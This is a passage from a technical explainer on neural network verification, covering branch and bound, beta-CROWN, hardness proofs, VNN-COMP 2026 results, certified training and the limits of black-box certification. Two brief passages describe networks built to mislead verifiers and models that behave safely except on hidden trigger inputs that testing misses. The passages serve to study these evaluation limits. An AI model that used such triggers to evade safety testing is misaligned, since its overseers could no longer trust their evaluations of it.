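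The solver's speed depends on the bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. On one MNIST network, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u in the encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u, the average rose to more than an hour.

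For that network, they could determine the exact worst-case error rate at a half-width of 0.1. The solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images, counting those the network misclassified without any perturbation, and proved robustness for the rest. PGD had found adversarial examples for 4.11%, and the best earlier certificates had failed to prove robustness for 5.82%. The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, that network misclassified 73% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 photographs.

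### Branch and bound, and the end of the small example

Branch and bound can use any sound lower bound in place of the linear program. The verifier first bounds the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem on the sign of an unstable neuron's input and bounds each half. It keeps splitting the unproved cases until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

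For the small network, linear relaxation gave a lower bound of −0.5 over the whole ball, so the verifier splits on the sign of z1 = x1 + x2.

On the side where z1 ≤ 0, the first hidden unit is 0 and the second is at most 2. So m ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which immediately proves this side.

On the side where z1 ≥ 0, the first hidden unit equals x1 + x2. The second is still unstable, and its upper line is z2/2 + 1, which gives

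m ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + x2) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.5 at (1, 1), so the verifier has to split again on the sign of z2. If z2 ≤ 0, then m = 2.5 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5. If z2 ≥ 0, then m = 2.5 − 2x1 ≥ 0.5.

The search ends with three cases (its leaves), each with a lower bound of 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.5 on the whole ball. The network's margin at (1, 0) is exactly 0.5, so this bound is the exact minimum.

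The search covered four patterns with three leaves. The reduction can be much greater in larger networks, because a proof for a case with k of n signs fixed covers up to 2^(n−k) patterns at once.

A verifier can also cut the input ball into smaller boxes. This narrows every neuron's range, which tightens the relaxation and makes more neurons stable. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues describes two rules for choosing which coordinate to split. The first picks the coordinate with the longest edge, and the second picks the one with the largest |a_i| times edge length, where a_i is the coordinate's coefficient in the linear lower bound. In the small network that bound is 0.5 − x1, so the second rule picks x1. Halving the range of x1, and then halving its upper half, gives [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], which is enough to prove the margin positive. Box splitting suits controllers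 with a handful of inputs, but an image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and halving each of them once would produce too many boxes to check.

### Putting a split into bound propagation

Fixing the sign of a neuron's input makes the neuron linear, but it also excludes part of the ball, and ordinary bound propagation does not account for this. A linear-programming solver does, but it is slow and hard to run on graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) accounts for the excluded part while keeping the speed of bound propagation.

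Move the ball of the small network to the centre (0, 0.5), so that x1 lies in [−1, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 1.5]. Consider the case z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, in which m = 2.5 − x1 + x2. Over the whole ball the minimum of this function is 1, at (1, −0.5). But z1 = 0.5 there, so this input doesn't belong to the case. Now take any number β ≥ 0. Throughout the case β·z1 is zero or negative, and adding it can only lower the right-hand side:

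m ≥ 2.5 − x1 + x2 + β(x1 + x2).

With β = 1 this is 2.5 + 2x2, whose minimum over the ball is 1.5. That is the exact minimum for the case, reached at (0.5, −0.5). Setting β = 0 gives the previous bound.

Beta-CROWN does this in every layer. During the backward pass, it adds β·z for each neuron that a split constrains to be non-positive and subtracts β·z for each neuron constrained to be non-negative. Each of these neurons has its own multiplier β. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can tune them by gradient steps, as it does the slopes α. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed l and u, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with the splits included.

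The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. Suppose x1 is at least 0.1 everywhere in the ball. Then z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 can't both hold, since z1 + z2 = 2x1. If both neurons get the same multiplier β, the lower bound in this case is 2.5 + 2βx1, which grows without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the case as empty. Branch and bound is complete with beta-CROWN but not with CROWN alone, because CROWN's plain bounds can't rule out such cases.

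Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 problems for a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each.

| Method | Average time | Problems out of time | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming (MIPplanet) | 2,850 s | 68% | not given |
| Branch and bound with linear programs (BaBSR) | 2,368 s | 36% | 1,021 |
| Branch and bound with CROWN bounds, without multipliers | 695 s | 17% | 119,523 |
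| Branch and bound with beta-CROWN | 118 s | 3% | 208,018 |

Beta-CROWN examined about 200 times as many cases as the method that uses linear programs, in a twentieth of the time. This advantage comes partly from a better rule for choosing which neuron to split. With BaBSR's older rule, Beta-CROWN took 226 seconds on average and timed out on 6% of the problems.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every real evaluation of the network but excludes some of the points that the relaxation allows. The joint inequality for h1 + h2 in the previous section is a cutting plane, and adding it proved the property on the original ball without a split. A verifier can give a cut its own multiplier and carry it through bound propagation, as it does with a split. Tjeng and colleagues note that cuts could tighten their encoding, because it doesn't use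 the ranges of the earlier values that make up z. Each cut adds work to every later bound, so the verifier has to pick useful ones from the many possible, which is difficult.

Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 extension of alpha-beta-CROWN, uses linear inequalities to shrink the region that still needs a proof. On the original ball, linear relaxation gave m ≥ 0.5 − x1. Any counterexample must therefore have x1 ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can drop the rest of the ball. On the remaining box, both z1 and z2 lie in [−0.5, 2], so the upper line of each ReLU drops to 0.8z + 0.4, and

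m ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(z1 + z2) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x1 ≥ 0.1.

One clipping step proves the property without a split, though it doesn't find the exact minimum. In a larger search, Clip-and-Verify also clips the individual cases and uses the inequalities to tighten l and u for neurons inside the network.

### Which case to examine next

The order of the search matters most when the property is false, because one counterexample ends the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) ranks the open cases by how likely each is to contain a counterexample. A case ranks higher if its lower bound is more negative and if it has been through more splits, since less of the negative bound is then due to relaxation. The paper's tool, Oliva, has two versions. One always takes the top case, and the other sometimes takes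 a less promising one, more often early in the search, in case the ranking is misleading. On 690 problems for five networks, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for false properties, since a verifier has to prove every case of a true property whatever the order.

E-Globe, from February 2026, improves both the search for counterexamples and the choice of splits. Li and colleagues write each unstable ReLU with two non-negative numbers p and q:

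z = p − q, h = p, p·q = 0.

Since one of the two must be zero, h is exactly ReLU(z). A nonlinear optimiser then searches for an input with a low margin. The margin it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, even if the optimiser stops at a local minimum. Beta-CROWN supplies the lower bound. The verifier stops when the upper bound is negative, when the lower bound is positive, or when the bounds are within a chosen distance ε of each other. In the last case the property may still be undecided, so E-Globe is formally incomplete.

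On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a half-width of 0.03, E-Globe's upper bounds averaged 0.003 above the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for PGD. The verifier then uses the on/off pattern at the low-margin input to guide its search, preferring splits that agree with it. This raised the lower bound faster than the standard rule did, but the reported comparison covers only one difficult image.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch and bound beyond single networks to verify a controller together with the physical system it steers, over several time steps. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, can split a neuron of the controller or refine the linear bounds on the system's motion, whichever seems more useful.

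### How hard is the problem in general?

None of these improvements removes the exponential worst case, and there is strong reason to think nothing will. A problem is in the class NP if a "yes" answer can be checked quickly using a short piece of evidence, where "quickly" means in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all of them, and most researchers believe that none exists.

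Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is a problem of this kind. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and closed them. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as evidence for a yes answer, without showing that a suitable input can be written down with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, from which a linear program can find the input.

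They also proved that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their construction starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions such as "x1 is true" or "x4 is false". The network has one input per variable, between 0 and 1, and computes

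y = (sum over variables of |x_i − 1/2|) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − t_j)).

Here t_j adds up the three conditions of clause j, counting x_i for "x_i is true" and 1 − x_i for "x_i is false". Two ReLUs can compute each absolute value. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches that value only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is then zero only if every clause has a true condition. So y reaches n/2 exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied together.

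Now let the margin be n/2 − y and take the ball with centre (1/2, …, 1/2) and half-width 1/2. The margin is positive on the whole ball exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was always fast could solve 3-SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard even for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves hardness for networks with ReLU activations only, and shows that the problem stays in NP for any piecewise linear activation.

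Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the distance to the nearest adversarial example, where n is the number of neurons in the network and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The theorem is for distance measured as the sum of the sizes of the changes to all coordinates (the l1 norm), so it doesn't directly cover the hypercubes considered here.

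These theorems concern guarantees for every possible network. Unless P = NP, any fast and sound verifier will leave some true properties unproved, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify around a particular photograph. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Stable ReLUs are linear, so only the unstable ones cause the exponential growth. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on MNIST, with a half-width of 0.1.

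| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained with a relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small, trained on PGD adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large, trained with a relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |

The two small networks have the same architecture, but one takes almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as the small ones, but it is faster to verify than the slower small network.

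The number of unstable neurons only roughly predicts the solving time, however. In the E-Globe experiments on CIFAR-10, mixed-integer programs with fewer than about 180 unstable neurons took anywhere from milliseconds to more than the 2,500-second limit. Those programs had to find the exact minimum, whereas Tjeng and colleagues asked only whether an adversarial example exists, which may explain part of the difference. The number of unstable neurons also increases with the half-width, because a larger ball gives every neuron a wider range. A network that is easy to verify on a small ball can therefore be impractical to verify on a larger one.

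## How far do white-box certificates reach in practice, and what do they leave unproved?

The annual competition VNN-COMP provides the best evidence on how many realistic problems today's verifiers can solve. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools from 11 teams on 3,618 problems, using rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit, and related problems form a benchmark.

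### The 2026 competition

The 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for formed the regular track, with 3,373 problems, and the other six formed an extended track. On each benchmark, the best tool received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so the highest possible score in the regular track was 2,400. The figures below are for that track only.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect answers |
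|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
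| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column counts both false proofs and counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Most of Agate's 955 errors, for example, come from a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list it as the VNN-COMP winner from 2021 to 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, and alpha-beta-CROWN won again.

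Vibecheck came second in both tracks in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running mostly on Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and slope optimisation, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that may be new. Vibecheck solved 56 fewer problems than the winner and 429 more than PyRAT, which came third. An older verifier from the same group, nnenum, solved fewer than half as many as Vibecheck and gave 58 incorrect answers, though it ran without a graphics processor.

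An incorrect answer loses as many points as 15 correct ones gain, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. NeuralSAT, for example, correctly solved 89% of the problems in safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but its 86 incorrect answers there reduced its score on the benchmark to zero. If it had returned "unknown" for all 94 problems it got wrong overall, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

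Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Most of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs therefore needed something beyond a single round of bound propagation.

SafeNLP alone supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 problems, and its networks have just 128 hidden units. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and developers may tune their tools for each benchmark. A user with a new network and default settings may get worse results than those in the table.

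### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

Verifiers now routinely handle the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, on which Reluplex ran for days. The competition includes 186 problems on the 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, and allows 116 seconds per problem. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186, and alpha-beta-CROWN typically took about two seconds per proof.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty unless we also know how much of the image may change. An input to VGG-16 has 150,528 coordinates, one for each colour of each pixel. Some of the 18 problems vary a single pixel, which leaves a region with at most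 three dimensions, while others vary the whole image. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved every problem, so its proofs include balls of full dimension. We still can't tell from 18 selected problems how often a verifier could certify VGG-16 around ordinary photographs.

The success rates on other image benchmarks also come from selected inputs. On residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 80% of 200 CIFAR-100 problems, and Vibecheck solved 89% of 200 problems from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The time limit was 100 seconds. The designers had removed images that plain CROWN could certify, so a verifier would do better on a random sample.

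Verifiers still can't certify some kinds of network, whatever their size. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers whose weights or activations take only the values −1 and +1. No tool proved any of its 45 properties. Alpha-beta-CROWN disproved 36 of them, and the other nine are unresolved.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify, because a verifier works on the weights. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but stable neurons become unstable. On a benchmark of 120 original and rewritten problems, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, while PyRAT solved 78%.

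### Memory and transformers

Verifiers run out of memory as well as time. Bound propagation normally keeps all the weights and all the linear bounds' coefficients on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the weights alone of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes. In their experiments, dividing both the weights and the coefficients between two processors reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor, but led to the looser bounds in deep networks described earlier.

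Their other scheme divides only the stored weights. Each processor holds half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before computing with it, and deletes it right after. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide, fully connected networks, this lowered peak memory use by 34% to 39%, and it also worked for a complete proof on one of the CIFAR-100 residual networks. But once branch and bound starts with optimised slopes, the slopes take up more memory than the weights, and dividing the weights doesn't reduce the memory the slopes use.

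Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operations. The alpha-beta-CROWN team deliberately kept the competition's two vision transformers small, with at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. For input balls with a half-width of 1/255, alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of 200 images and Vibecheck for 111.

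ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "proved" for all 200, but that result is hard to judge. ACT came tenth overall, and on the CIFAR-100 benchmark it proved 35 properties while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. The competition's rules count a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT would have received full marks whether or not its additional proofs are valid.

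ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal by the NeuralSAT team cited by Ladner and colleagues, is a first attempt at verifying large GPT models. Even choosing the region is a problem for language models, because the input is a sequence of discrete words and most points in a ball around their numerical representations don't correspond to any text.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

The alternative to a stronger verifier is a network that is easier to verify. Certified training builds the verifier's bounds into the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For two classes, a common loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is large when the margin m is negative and close to zero when m is large. The small network on the ball with centre (0, 0) and half-width 1 gives three different values:

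| Margin in the formula | Value of m | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True minimum over the ball | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Lower bound from intervals | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Ordinary training reduces the loss at the centre of the ball. Adversarial training reduces the loss at the worst point PGD finds, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss of 0.47. Certified training reduces the loss computed from the interval lower bound on the margin, which is never lower than the true worst-case loss. Once this computed loss falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the margin bound is positive and intervals alone certify the ball.

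Reducing this loss can make a network certifiable around one input but cause it to misclassify others. Suppose training halves the four weights in the first layer of the small network. Each hidden unit then lies in [0, 1], so the interval bound rises from −1.5 to 0.5 and certifies the ball. But the network now responds half as strongly to every input. At (1.5, 0), class B used to score 3 and beat class A's 2.5. It now scores 1.5, and the network predicts A. If inputs near (1.5, 0) belong to class B, this prediction is wrong.

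*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes how methods manage this trade-off. Gowal and colleagues start with the ordinary loss and a tiny ball, then shift weight to the interval loss and enlarge the ball over hundreds of passes through the data. Without this gradual start, training is unstable. A more recent method, MTL-IBP, mixes the interval loss with the loss at a PGD point:

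loss = λ · (loss from intervals) + (1 − λ) · (loss at the PGD point), with λ between 0 and 1.

Another method, SABR, uses PGD to choose a smaller box inside the ball and propagates intervals through that box only. This bound doesn't cover the whole ball, so it isn't a certificate. The certificates don't depend on it, because a separate verifier computes them after training, usually with branch and bound. Intervals give the loosest bounds of the methods described so far, but the best current training methods rely on them.

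The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a complete verifier proves that the class is the same throughout the ball. Standard accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without perturbation. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, which Ladner and colleagues present as the state of the art. Alpha-beta-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 test images.

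| Images and half-width | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
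| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

With a half-width of 8/255, the better network has a proof for about a third of the CIFAR-10 images and misclassifies more than 40% even without a perturbation. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly, so the loss of accuracy is considerable.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. Adding the undecided images to the certified ones gives an upper limit on the share of images for which the network is both robust and correct. With a half-width of 2/255, that share lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network may well be more robust, despite its lower certified accuracy.

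A single pair of accuracies per method can also mislead, because changing a setting such as λ raises one accuracy and lowers the other. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* therefore compares whole sets of trade-offs. Its automated search varies all of a method's settings together and keeps every configuration that no other beats on both accuracies. For most methods, the search found better configurations than earlier papers had reported, so part of the apparent progress between methods came from unequal tuning. Recent gains were smaller than researchers had claimed, especially for larger half-widths. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified accuracy.

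### Real numbers and rounded ones

All the proofs in the previous two sections are about a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after each operation. The result can then depend on the order of additions.

Suppose that, at some input, a network adds up its margin as

1 + 10^8 − 10^8 − 0.5.

The exact sum is 0.5. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart, so a processor adding from left to right rounds 1 + 10^8 to 10^8 and gets −0.5. The deployed network changes its prediction even though the proof about real numbers is correct.

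Verifiers also make rounding errors, and one that doesn't account for them can produce a false proof. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for runs on CPUs. Rounding this way keeps the bound valid for the margin in exact arithmetic, but not necessarily for the margin the deployed network computes. In the example, a verifier that first cancels the two large terms gets exactly 0.5 without any rounding, while the deployed network still outputs −0.5.

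*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network's real-number output, and practically sound if it correctly bounds what the deployed program returns, whatever order of operations and precision the hardware uses. In the paper's experiments, networks built to detect these hardware details and change their behaviour accordingly misled every verifier tested. A buyer of a network from an untrusted supplier therefore has reason to worry even if the verifier works as designed.

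In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually much smaller than in this example, and they matter mainly when the margin is close to zero. The competition had to deal with such cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the input or output limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it with a point slightly outside the ball, and both answers could count as correct.

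Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within its limits, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of a reference program. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its answer doesn't count against tools that returned "proved". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference program also rounds.

A certified lower bound of 0.1, for example, leaves ample room for such errors, but a bound of 0.00001 doesn't, even though both count equally as certificates.

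### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program, and bugs can make it unsound even if its method is sound. Most benchmarks can't reveal this, because nobody knows the right answer when all tools fail to find a counterexample. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition address this problem.

Zhou and colleagues originally built SoundnessBench from networks with planted counterexamples, and it now has a competition version with 60 problems on two networks. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, so a complete verifier can find violations that ordinary attacks miss. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers, all on problems with a known counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave one, on a problem that no tool solved. That error was presumably a counterexample that failed the check, not a false proof, since nobody produced a valid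 counterexample for that problem. Without the error, alpha-beta-CROWN would have placed first on the benchmark.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas as networks, so the correct answers are known in advance. The encoding is similar to the one in Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof. The verifier SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers and CORA gave one, all for satisfiable formulas. The satisfying inputs lie exactly on the boundary of the property, where a tiny rounding error can reverse a verifier's answer.

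Developers can also test a verifier by checking its intermediate results. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares each neuron's value with the range the verifier derived for it. A single value outside its range reveals a bug. Finding none doesn't prove the verifier correct, just as failed attacks don't prove a network robust. Vibecheck's record of no incorrect answers is likewise good evidence that it works, but not proof.

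Some "proved" results don't come from a proof. NNV and n2v include a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox can return "proved" based on its samples.

A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, the proof could list the final cases, the slopes and multipliers in each, and the resulting lower bounds. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole ball, that every slope is between 0 and 1, that no multiplier is negative, and that every bound follows from these values and is positive. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier and can calculate with exact fractions, because it doesn't have to search for good splits or optimise anything.

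For the small network, such a proof has three cases, but real proofs can be very long. In the beta-CROWN experiments described earlier, the average problem took about 208,000 cases. Ladner and colleagues cite several research projects on verifiers that produce proofs, including one by the NeuralSAT team, and list requiring proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof applies only to the network with exact real-number arithmetic, unless the proof system also models how the deployed program rounds.

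### What the ball leaves out

Even a perfect proof covers only the inputs in its region. For a network with few inputs, that region can include every input that matters. The competition's cersyve benchmark covers control systems with two to six state variables, and its properties range over the entire bounded state space. Images have too many coordinates for a proof over the whole input space, and no formula defines which images show a cat. Verifiers instead use a small ball around a photograph, assuming that tiny changes to pixels don't alter what the photograph shows.

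Many harmless changes fall outside the ball. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but pixels along a sharp edge may switch from dark to light, a change far larger than 8/255. Widening the ball doesn't solve this. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a ball of half-width 0.5 around any image contains the uniform grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. So if two photographs show different things, no classifier can be correct throughout both balls, because it would have to give the grey image two different labels.

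Some benchmarks replace the ball with a region that comes closer to real changes:

- MetaRoom concerns camera movement in a room. For each pixel, it takes the range of values that occur as the camera moves or turns slightly. A proof then covers every camera position in the range. Four tools proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.
- The distribution-shift benchmark connects a digit classifier to a generative network that produces slanted versions of a digit, and places the ball around the generator's input. Six tools solved all 72 problems, 64 of them with a proof. Such a proof covers only slanted digits that the generator can produce.
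- SafeNLP rewrites a sentence in several ways that keep its meaning, converts each version to 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains them all. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 418 of these boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

The MetaRoom and safeNLP boxes also contain points that no camera position or sentence produces, so a counterexample may be one of these points and never occur in practice. In safeNLP, a new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

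A stable prediction can also be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes stable mistakes because it uses the true labels, but a user who submits a new photograph usually has no label to check the prediction against.

A new photograph also needs its own proof, because the certificates for test images cover only the balls around those images. For other photographs, certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample. With 10,000 test images, the 66.04% in the table has a sampling error of about one percentage point if the new photographs come from the same source as the test set.

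## Why can a finite number of queries not prove the same thing?

All the proofs so far have used the network's weights. A customer who can only submit inputs has a finite list of inputs and outputs, and many networks fit the same list. If any of them violates the property, the list can't prove that the one being queried has it.

### Two networks with the same answers

Take the small network again, on the ball with centre (0, 0) and half-width 1, and the three inputs from the failed attack in the first section: (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). Now build a second network by adding 2b to the score of class B, where

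b(x) = ReLU(0.5 − |x1 − 1| − |x2|).

The function b is a small bump that reaches 0.5 at the input (1, 0) and is zero wherever |x1 − 1| + |x2| is at least 0.5. That region includes all three queried inputs, so the two networks give the same answers on them. At (1, 0), however, the first network has a margin of 0.5 and the second has 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Two ReLUs can compute each absolute value, so the second network is an ordinary ReLU network with five extra hidden units.

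The general proof is just as short. Let m be the margin and suppose the queries have all returned positive values. Pick any input p in the ball that is not among them, and let r be the distance from p to the nearest query. Define

m'(x) = m(x) − (m(p) + 1) · max(0, 1 − ‖x − p‖/r).

The subtracted term is zero at every query, so m' gives the same answers as m, but m'(p) = −1. A rule that uses only these answers and returns "proved" for m must also return "proved" for m', which is incorrect. A sound verifier that has only the answers as information about the model can therefore find counterexamples but can never return "proved".

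The argument holds whatever the property is. It applies to the trust regions of Dhurandhar and colleagues, because a bump in the model's output at an unqueried input lowers the explanation's fidelity there.

### Adaptive and random queries

An adaptive procedure, which chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, does no better, because we can build m' after the procedure has finished with m. The procedure makes the same first query to both and gets the same answer, so it makes the same second query, and so on to the end.

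Random queries need a slightly longer argument because we can't know in advance where they will fall. Suppose we divide the ball into N separate cells. A procedure that makes n queries hits at most n cells, so at least one cell has a probability of n/N or less of being hit. We put the bump in that cell. With the same random draws, the procedure behaves identically on both models unless it hits that cell. If it certifies the good model with probability 99%, it therefore certifies the bad one with probability at least 99% − n/N. For 1,000 queries and a million cells, this lower bound is 98.9%.

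So a finite number of queries cannot establish a claim about every input in the ball, even at a modest confidence level, because N can be as large as we like.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) proves the equivalent result for finding a function's maximum. For any search method, number of queries and size of error, there is a function with a finite Lipschitz constant on which the method misses the maximum by at least that error, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

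*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests of AI models. The model behaves safely except on a hidden set of trigger inputs, chosen at random so that each input is included with probability ε. However an evaluator picks the next input, it is a trigger with probability ε, so n queries miss all the triggers with probability at least 1 − nε. Missed triggers matter more if they are more common in use than in testing. Suppose they make up one in a million test inputs and 10% of real inputs, and that the model always fails on them and never otherwise. Srivastava's bound implies that, after 100,000 random tests, every method of estimating the real failure rate has an expected error of at least 0.023 on some model of this type.

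### When a few labels are enough

These arguments work only if a second model also fits the answers. If we know in advance that the model belongs to a restricted class, that class may not contain a second model that fits. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study which classes allow certification. Their certifier is a third party that sees only the predicted label, not the scores.

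A certifier estimates the robust loss, which is the probability that some allowed perturbation of a random labelled example makes the classifier predict the wrong label. It receives a random sample of labelled examples and may query the classifier. A class of classifiers is certifiable if, for every ε and δ, some certifier estimates the robust loss to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The numbers of examples and queries may depend on ε and δ, but not on the classifier or the distribution of examples.

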